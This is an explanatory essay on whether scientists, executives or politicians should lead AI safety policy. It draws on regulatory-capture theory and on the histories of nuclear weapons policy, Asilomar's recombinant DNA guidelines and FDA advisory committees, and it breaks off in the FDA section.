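# Technical experts, executives and politicians in AI safety policy: who shapes the rules

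## What would it mean for technical experts to lead AI safety policy?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and official practices meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report accidents, or open its safety practices to an outside inspector. Some writers argue that scientists and engineers, rather than AI company executives or politicians, should lead the work of choosing the tests, writing the definitions and deciding how much risk is too much.

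### Three overlapping groups

In this debate, a technical expert is someone whose standing comes from scientific or engineering knowledge of AI, whoever employs them. An executive runs a company and answers to its owners. A politician holds public office, usually by election, and answers to voters.

Many people belong to more than one group. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) starts from Feynman and Turing and reads like the work of scientists, though Hassabis and Manyika are both senior figures at Google. People also commonly move between groups. Marietje Schaake worked on technology policy as a Dutch member of the European Parliament before becoming a Stanford fellow (Albergotti, 2024, *Former European Parliament member and tech critic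 talks AI*).

The overlap can make even a simple count difficult. When the US Senate invited technology leaders to a forum on AI in 2023, The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* complained that researchers, ethicists and advocates had only three seats. One went to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Another went to Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who had suggested that officials wrongly assume academics and civil society groups know less about the technology than companies do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the experts who write to US regulators also come from industry, academia and civil society. Putting "the experts" in charge therefore leaves open whether to include company scientists, who have the closest view of unreleased models but whose salaries come from selling models.

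### Five things an expert can do

"Leading" could mean any of several jobs, which carry very different amounts of power.

- Setting the agenda means getting a danger onto the list of problems that lawmakers feel they must address. The scientists and executives who signed a 2023 letter comparing the threat from AI to nuclear war did this without proposing any rule.
- Advising means answering a government's technical questions, often through an advisory body, a committee that does not take the final decision.
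- Drafting means writing the words of a law, or of a standard that a law tells companies to follow.
- Testing means checking a model or a company against a rule. When someone outside the company examines its safety practices, the check is a third-party audit.
- Deciding means choosing the rule, or holding a veto over it.

Some proposals would give technical experts the less powerful roles. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would have the community around NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, help set the agenda and advise by working out what scientists agree on. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls, which would take drafting and testing away from both politicians and companies.

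### Chehadé's argument

In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), Fadi Chehadé argues that technical experts should lead first, with governments and companies following later. Chehadé is an investor who once headed ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He says governments cannot write rules as fast as the technology changes. The European Union, for example, spent years on its AI Act and risked having an outdated law by the time it applied. National rules also stop at borders that AI crosses. Companies, in his view, give safety a low priority because they are racing for profit with billions of dollars behind them. He adds that both groups need restraint, because either could use AI for surveillance or to control the public.

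That leaves scientists, who Chehadé thinks understand their creations and how they might develop better than most people do. As evidence, he credits scientists with taming nuclear weapons through the Pugwash meeting of 1957 and genetic engineering through the Asilomar meeting of 1975, and the internet's inventors with the protocols that let it grow.

From these cases, Chehadé concludes that scientists should shape a framework of safeguards, companies should adopt it voluntarily, and governments should enforce it only when necessary, through laws that follow the framework. He wants to begin with a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists" of no more than two dozen participants, drawn from all the countries where advanced AI is being developed. His model participant is Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely. The choice of participants must reassure the public that they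 are not influenced by profit, special interests or geopolitics. The scientists would thus set the agenda, draft the framework and come close to deciding policy, since companies and governments would join later to carry out what they wrote.

Chehadé's proposed order of work fits poorly with his premises. If companies racing to develop AI give safety a low priority, it is hard to see why they would adopt the framework voluntarily. The fallback is enforcement by governments, which he describes as too slow and too confined by borders. A ready-made framework would save legislators some drafting time, but it would not give them inspectors or authority in other countries. His case against companies and governments favours scientists only if scientists escape the same pressures. He would invite only independent scientists, but he does not show how many leading AI scientists would qualify.

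The historical comparison remains popular. Digital Tonto's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed or Will It Govern Us* contrasts the nuclear scientists and biologists who raised the alarm with Silicon Valley executives who, according to the article, will not contain their own technology. But raising an alarm only puts an issue on the agenda. Chehadé's argument depends on the stronger historical claim that scientists' frameworks became the rules.

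### Keeping chief executives out, or keeping builders in

Schaake's case is narrower. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Wheeler (2023) described increasingly frequent requests of this kind from the heads of AI companies. Schaake replied to these requests in *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, a column that Today in the Markets republished.

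Schaake's main comparison is with banking. If the head of JPMorgan told Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers and that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering, she argues, Congress would ridicule him. Yet senators asked Altman to suggest people who might run an AI regulator. Schaake also doubts the executives' alarm, because those who signed warnings about extinction could already have slowed down and almost none did. She notes that critics worry talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from current discrimination and bias. She also points out that Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over regulation there, days after telling Congress he welcomed regulation.

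Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, had argued that only companies have the expertise to develop safeguards. Schaake answers that lawmakers regulate farming and medicine without being experts in either. She thinks they lack access to information that companies keep to themselves, so she would make that information accessible and pay attention to independent research. She would still listen to executives, but without taking their word. Neither she nor Chehadé trusts companies to write the rules. He would have scientists write them, while she prefers elected lawmakers, whose own expertise, she writes, is "that of the democratic process".

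By 2026 executives regularly visited Congress and their companies were spending on elections. That April, Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, a feature for the news site Semafor, asked three people about their influence. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Nathan Leamer replied that shutting them out "sets the table for ignorant policy", because the people who build the models know them in the most detail. Leamer has a stake in the answer because he directs Build American AI, an affiliate of the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future (a super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but is not allowed to coordinate with candidates).

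Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made the more careful case for involving companies. He said industry knows things that governments do not about the abilities that emerge in new models, how well safety tests work, and changes in training methods. Officials may not even know what to ask. He thinks regulation is too urgent to wait for government to close that gap, so government needs industry's help, even though campaign money and staff moving between the two have damaged trust in it.

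The three agree more than they appear to. Hauser wants the government to gather as much information from companies as it can, and Leamer accepts a role for academics, voters and public oversight. Nobody in the exchange proposes to legislate without consulting the developers. They differ over whether a company that supplies the facts should also draft the law. Leamer's argument from knowledge does not settle that, because a company can explain how a test works without choosing the passing score. Chilukuri's point is harder to answer, because officials who cannot judge a company's explanation may accept the passing score that comes with it.

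Critics have since argued further against letting companies write the rules. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash* that companies unable to oppose every rule now try to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, argues that a federal bill Anthropic had been circulating was self-serving. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, blames both officials and executives for making the choices in private, and wants the public involved. Austin's complaint suggests that companies and governments are not simply on opposing sides. At a 2026 meeting of G20 trade ministers, AI executives helped the Trump administration argue against strict rules, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World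 Leaders*.

### Capture

Schaake and Hauser fear what economists and political scientists call regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator serves the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's influence. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a company might prefer a licensing rule to a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while licensing keeps them out. Ordinary voters each lose too little from such rules to oppose them.

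Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were short and trucks therefore threatened railways most, which suggests that the railways influenced the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay the alternative explanation that thinly populated states have both longer railway journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern.

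That weakness led later scholars to ask for better proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry deliberately acted in ways that plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. The public is still better off with a weakly captured rule than without it, but under strong capture it would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Capture can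 also weaken or remove rules, which they call corrosive capture.

AI has the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and a concentration of resources, and adds that large firms often promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as one argument against having any central government regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's reasoning, the risk alone does not justify that conclusion, because a weakly captured regulator may still be better than none.

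### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Experts can steer a decision too. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the available choices, often to one, from the honest broker, who tries to clarify or widen them. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers their flight options without saying which to book. An AI scientist who tells a legislator what three possible testing rules would catch, miss and cost is acting as an honest broker, while a colleague who uses the same data to campaign for the strictest rule is an issue advocate.

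Pielke regards open advocacy as a healthy part of democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as a scientific finding. In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) warned that advocacy was crowding out the other roles experts can play. He thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do, because no one person can see an issue from every side. Chehadé's conference would be a committee, but its task would be to produce one framework for others to adopt, which is closer to advocacy in Pielke's terms.

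Some scholars doubt that anyone can be a neutral broker. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency, and that experts should admit which one they serve and then help solve the common problem. This disagreement matters less for assessing what experts have achieved, because both advocates and brokers can succeed or fail at changing a law.

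### How to tell who shaped a rule

Saying that a group shaped a rule is a causal claim. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three ways to test such claims. Researchers can trace a decision step by step from a group's request to the result, but this tends to miss influence because private conversations leave gaps in the record. They can ask the participants, who may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid rousing opponents. Or they can measure how close the result came to each group's wishes, but this tends to overstate influence because groups often get what they want for reasons unrelated to them. Dür suggests combining methods so that their errors offset each other.

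In practice that means keeping four records. The first is a list of what each side wanted before the bargaining began, taken from documents of the time because people later revise their memories. The second is a clause-by-clause comparison of successive texts, since a group may win the one clause it cares about and lose ten others. The third is a timeline of every change and every attempt at persuasion. The fourth, by far the hardest to produce, is an estimate of what the text would have been without the group, given public opinion, rival lobbies and what officials already intended.

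Meetings and money cannot replace these records. Groups sometimes lobby loudly to satisfy their own members. Others barely need to lobby because officials anticipate their anger, as Dür thinks the European Commission probably does with farmers when it plans agricultural reforms. Spending is also a poor guide, since *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that resources explained less than five percent of the difference between success and failure across 98 American policy issues.

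A law that matches what a group wanted can mislead people about that group's influence. In an invented case, a state bill requires AI developers to report serious accidents within 2 days. An association of scientists wants 10 days so that the reports will be accurate. The companies want 60, hold forty meetings with legislators and spend two million dollars. The final law gives developers 10 days, as the scientists wanted, and a newspaper declares that the scientists beat the lobbyists.

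One measure that Dür describes is how much closer the final text is than the first text to what a group wanted. If *p* is what the group wanted, *a* the first text and *b* the final text, the group's gain is |*p* − *a*| − |*p* − *b*|. For the scientists that is 8 − 0, or 8 days. For the companies it is 58 − 50, also 8 days. The measure cannot show whether either group caused its gain.

The change from 2 days to 10 appears in a committee amendment of 3 March. According to a staff memo of 1 March, it copies the state's rule for chemical plants. The companies held their first meeting on 12 March, and the scientists sent their only letter on 20 March. Neither group caused the change, unless one of them had worked on it privately before then.

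Now suppose that in April a legislator proposes an amendment to change the bill's 10 days to 60, the scientists object, and the legislator withdraws it. The bill's text is unchanged, but the scientists may still have had real influence. They did only if the amendment would otherwise have become law, which it would not have if the governor had already promised to veto anything longer than 10 days.

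## Did scientists write the rules for nuclear weapons and genetic engineering?

The historical record supports Chehadé much better on genetic engineering than on nuclear weapons. Molecular biologists wrote safety rules that a US government committee adopted the day after their Asilomar meeting ended. Nuclear scientists failed to stop the use of the atomic bomb or the building of the hydrogen bomb. They won a law on civilian control and later helped make a test ban possible, though politicians settled the ban's terms.

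### The Franck Report

On 2 June 1945, weeks before the United States tested its first atomic bomb, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago learned at a briefing what the Interim Committee, a group advising President Truman, had concluded about the bomb's use. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a burst of activity there after the briefing. Seven of the laboratory's scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report on 11 June.

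*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists' main concern was a postwar arms race. They argued that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science. After that, safety would depend on an international agreement with real inspection, and other countries would hardly trust a proposal from a nation that had just used such a weapon without warning. If no agreement was possible, they thought it better to keep the bomb hidden for longer, since revealing it would start the race. They expected other nations to catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the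 report.

The Franck group's report did not change the decision to use the bomb. The Interim Committee had concluded on 1 June, ten days before the group finished, that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The government also consulted Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who formed the committee's scientific panel. They answered in mid-June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. A July petition to Truman from Manhattan Project scientists also failed to change the decision, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

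Franck's group could not appeal to the public either, because the report was secret. Military censors later altered it in ink, softening its statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

### Civilian control of atomic energy

After the war, scientists could campaign openly, and they had more success. The War Department had helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under a powerful commission whose top posts could be held by military officers. Researchers who shared restricted information would have risked prison. Truman endorsed the bill on 3 October 1945, and the House Military Affairs Committee planned a single day of hearings.

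Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to object to the bill. They lobbied members of Congress and set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists in a small office with one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The group was soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, and *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts its peak membership at about 3,000. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, backed the campaign. The House committee added a second day of hearings and, as Time's *The Guilty Men* reported, began overhauling the bill under pressure from scientists' many protests.

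Truman then withdrew his support. A Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent much of November and December learning about atomic physics. Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a replacement bill that gave five civilian commissioners control over nuclear materials and weapons production. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed it because he wanted tighter security and a larger military role. Congress passed the bill in July 1946, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

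The scientists lost on some points. The Senate added a committee through which the armed forces could press their views. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes also added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, although the scientists had wanted openness. Civilian control also did not put scientists in charge. Robert Bacher was the only physicist among the first five commissioners, who also included a lawyer and a former financial regulator.

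This is still good evidence of influence. The President had endorsed one bill, scientists attacked it in public, he dropped it, and a scientist advised the committee that wrote the next one. It is harder to say what Congress would have done without them, since large civic groups also opposed military control. Scientists also disagreed among themselves. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime research, testified for the May-Johnson bill. According to Atomic Archive, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The scientists who campaigned against the bill won as what Pielke calls issue advocates, with allies who represented far more voters than they did.

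### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 led the Atomic Energy Commission to ask its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "super", with hundreds of times the power of existing bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed such an effort.

Part of their answer was technical. They said that only a full test could show whether a design would work, but that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. If it worked, engineers could make it larger almost without limit by adding cheap fuel. Its special use would be to destroy very large areas, which would kill civilians in great numbers.

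The members then gave moral and political advice. Six of them wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light", but wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge against developing it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The General Advisory Committee also recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, and none of the eight proposed disarmament.

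The commissioners were divided. In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they could not settle the question within the commission. Military leaders and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, as did some eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the advisers' five-year estimate. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955, although the majority had doubted that it would have one within a decade.

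A later reassessment, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the committee's opposition basically correct, but the advisers still lost. They had an official position and access to secret information, and they were nearly unanimous on the immediate question, which is more than most scientific advisers have. Truman also had to weigh the risk of a Soviet bomb and the reaction in Congress, and he gave their views no special weight on those questions.

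Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, at a time of intense suspicion of communists, and a board examined him the following spring. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the commission's lawyer confronted him with the advisers' majority statement that the bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme, not only a crash version. The board voted two to one against him, and in June 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny him clearance. The commission's majority cited his character and associations, not his opinion on the bomb. Even so, other advisers had seen a government lawyer treat five-year-old technical and moral advice as possible evidence of unreliability. The US Energy Secretary annulled the decision in 2022.

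### Pugwash and the test ban

The Pugwash meetings, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, privately brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The first was held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the meetings with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and several later agreements, but does not explain how. For the test ban, the work of scientists who officially advised governments is easier to trace.

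In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. In spring 1958 they told him that a halt to nuclear testing would, on balance, favour the United States. But a ban would be worth little if either side could cheat, so Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to let scientists work out which tests instruments could detect.

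The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries. It designed a network of roughly 170 land stations, supported by ships and aircraft, that was meant to detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists gave the American and Soviet governments a shared technical description of a problem those governments had previously argued about in public. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests.

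The agreement soon weakened. American underground tests that autumn suggested the network would have more trouble telling small explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and Soviet officials resented attempts to reopen the Geneva findings. Negotiators then argued for years about how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. Seismologists could help estimate how much cheating each number of visits would catch, but the governments had to decide how much risk of cheating or spying to accept.

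At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, Soviet and American participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea that December, but it did not settle the argument over inspection. In Moscow in July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without visiting the other. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, despite objections from Teller and others.

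Scientists had therefore helped start the talks and define what could be verified under a ban. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed governments towards a treaty. Those who had wanted to end all testing got a partial ban, and both superpowers kept testing underground.

### A voluntary pause in genetic engineering

The biologists of the 1970s were in a different position because they ran the laboratories where the work was done. They had learned to cut DNA at chosen points, join pieces from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, her instructor at a summer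 course, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) adds that Mertz already had ethical doubts about genetic engineering and told Berg she would not continue the original project.

The technique quickly became easier. At a 1973 conference, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining genes from two sources, and participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts what followed, partly from first-hand experience, because Donald Fredrickson became director in 1975 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

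In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg later told Discover that other work seemed harmless, and that moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli* was safe enough to do in a kitchen sink. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

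No law required anyone to follow the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed".

### How Asilomar matched containment to risk

About 150 people, some 90 of them American, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They knew too little to calculate the chance that an altered bacterium would escape and cause disease, and they feared the experiments that might have let them find out. They settled on stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

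| Level of risk | Main physical precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Putting mammal or bird DNA into specially weakened bacteria |
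| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

The other main safeguard was biological. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and DNA carriers that could grow only in those bacteria, so that if a flask broke, its contents should die. Berg and colleagues thought this could improve safety by many orders of magnitude, and they allowed researchers to use less elaborate laboratories for some work as safer bacteria became available. They still told scientists to defer some experiments, including those using toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The limits were meant to be strict at first and to change as evidence came in.

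The scientists reached agreement less smoothly than their finished statement suggests. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labour might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers drafted a statement overnight and presented it to the participants in the morning. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, one of the inventors of gene cloning, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause the year before.

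### From a conference statement to federal guidelines

The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The scientists' influence is unusually clear because Berg's committee had asked for both the advisory committee and the conference that produced the statement. No other group had a competing text ready.

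The advisory committee then spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Fredrickson, the director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. The hearing, held in February 1976, led mainly to additions to the administrative machinery. He issued the guidelines on 23 June. Scientists had written most of the substance, but the decision was his as a government official.

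The NIH rules were guidelines rather than regulations, so they carried no criminal penalties. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that scientists complied partly from professional duty and partly for fear of losing their NIH grants. Other federal research agencies soon applied the same rules to the work they supported. Companies that used their own money could ignore them, as The Harvard Crimson was still pointing out in 1978.

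Because of that gap, members of the 95th Congress (1977–78) introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. NIH staff helped prepare a modest bill that would have extended the guidelines to everyone and overridden local rules, but Senator Edward Kennedy rewrote it radically. He had already complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, reports that 137 delegates at a 1977 research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's version. By then Berg, Cohen and others who had raised the alarm thought they had greatly overstated the danger. Fredrickson says that legislators' enthusiasm cooled after the scientists' appeals. The National Library of Medicine attributes the bills' failure to divisions within Congress between those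 who wanted penalties, those who trusted scientists and those who preferred local control. These explanations are compatible, because a divided Congress is easier to stop. The biologists had largely written the existing rules and were now defending them against stricter ones from outside, much as an organised industry might.

NIH loosened the guidelines from January 1979. The new version exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless, reduced containment for others and returned more responsibility to universities. A 1977 workshop had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson admits that the biologists should have consulted experts on infection much earlier, and that he had failed to provide a proper way to revise the rules.

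The loosening came with political concessions. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, took over the appointment of the advisory committee's members and added more people from outside science. Fredrickson feared that they would not follow the technical issues, but later thought they had reduced the tension. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already given lay people a larger role. Scientists feared a ban there, but after an eight-member citizens' board studied the research at Harvard and MIT, the city council allowed it to resume under rules that Time's *Doomsday* called only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

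### What the organisers left out

Berg chose the guests at Asilomar himself, mostly for their scientific expertise. The journalists who attended agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that the field could not wisely regulate itself and that the public must take part. Copies circulated on the third day, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

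The agenda, like the guest list, was narrow. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how debate moved in these years from whether people should alter human nature to how laboratories could prevent an accidental release. Yi reports several historians' objection that the organisers treated risk as a technical matter and excluded wider moral and social questions. One participant later regretted that the meeting had done little about the effect of big business on universities. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, who could have informed the meeting about deliberate misuse.

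The narrow agenda was practical because biologists might agree in four days on gloves, airlocks and weakened bacteria, but almost certainly not on the future of human heredity. The problem was that scientists alone decided which questions could wait. A critic quoted in Time's *Doomsday* compared them to arsonists who had set up a fire brigade. NIH was open to a similar charge because it both funded and policed the research, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered an irreconcilable conflict of interest.

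Defenders answer that the system worked. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) credit the meeting they helped organise with opening an exceptional era for science and public discussion of science policy. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research had produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. Compliance was good but imperfect. Yi cites a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

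The absence of disaster is weak evidence that the rules prevented one. If the feared bacteria were never likely to spread, as most biologists soon believed, the first guidelines were stricter than necessary and would have looked successful regardless. Fredrickson himself argues against judging Asilomar by the harms that did not appear. The firmer achievement is that scientists stopped work they had much to gain from continuing, and resumed it under limits that most of them accepted while the danger was still unknown.

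### Why the biologists had more power

In 1945 the American government owned the bomb, the uranium, the laboratories and the secrets. Physicists could advise or resign, but they could not withhold a weapon that already existed. In 1974 the biologists had the materials in their own laboratories, and the pause took effect because the people asked to stop were doing the experiments themselves. They also had few corporate employers to consult. Of the roughly 150 participants Fredrickson lists at Asilomar, six worked for companies or company-run research institutes.

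Commercial interest was small but growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that in 2008 Berg doubted such a conference could happen again. Companies had little comparable stake in the nuclear decisions of the 1940s, when the scientists' main opponents were officials who feared losing a military advantage.

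The biologists also had NIH, which could cut off funding to a laboratory that broke the rules. The hydrogen bomb's critics had no similar body to enforce limits, because the government that would have had to restrain the programme wanted it. The test ban depended on each superpower being able to detect the other's violations.

Frontier AI combines the less favourable parts of both histories. Companies own the most capable models and employ many of the scientists who understand them best. Gardels argues that the companies' billions and governments' security concerns have put development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". A conference of independent scientists could still write a framework, but most of them could not pause the work by stopping their own, and a research agency cannot discipline a company that does not need its grants.

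## How often do governments follow standing technical committees?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the power over companies that NIH lacked, since no company may sell a new medicine in the United States without its approval. Before deciding, the agency can put the application to a standing committee of outside experts. Its decisions match the committees' votes nearly nine times in ten. But the FDA might have made the same decisions without the advice, and it now asks for advice less often than it did. Permanent committees on reactor safety and ozone-depleting chemicals have worked differently, partly because other people appoint them and governments consult them under other rules.

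### From appointment to vote at the FDA

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Permanent members, mostly doctors, researchers and statisticians, usually serve for several years. The agency adds temporary members who know the disease or method in question. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voters at 88 drug meetings were temporary members. The median committee had 15 voters.

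Members of FDA advisory committees disclose their finances on a form, and federal rules keep them out of meetings that could affect their own financial interests. The committees also include patient and consumer representatives. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) reports that these representatives often have ties to groups funded by drug companies, and that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties.

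Before a meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers set out their analyses of the clinical trials. The committee questions both, hears from the public and votes on a question FDA staff wrote, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the agency. The law requires open meetings, with rare exceptions.

### What the vote counts found

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared advisory committee votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency departed from the committees' advice 22 percent of the time, usually by being stricter. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports 62 stricter decisions and 21 looser ones.

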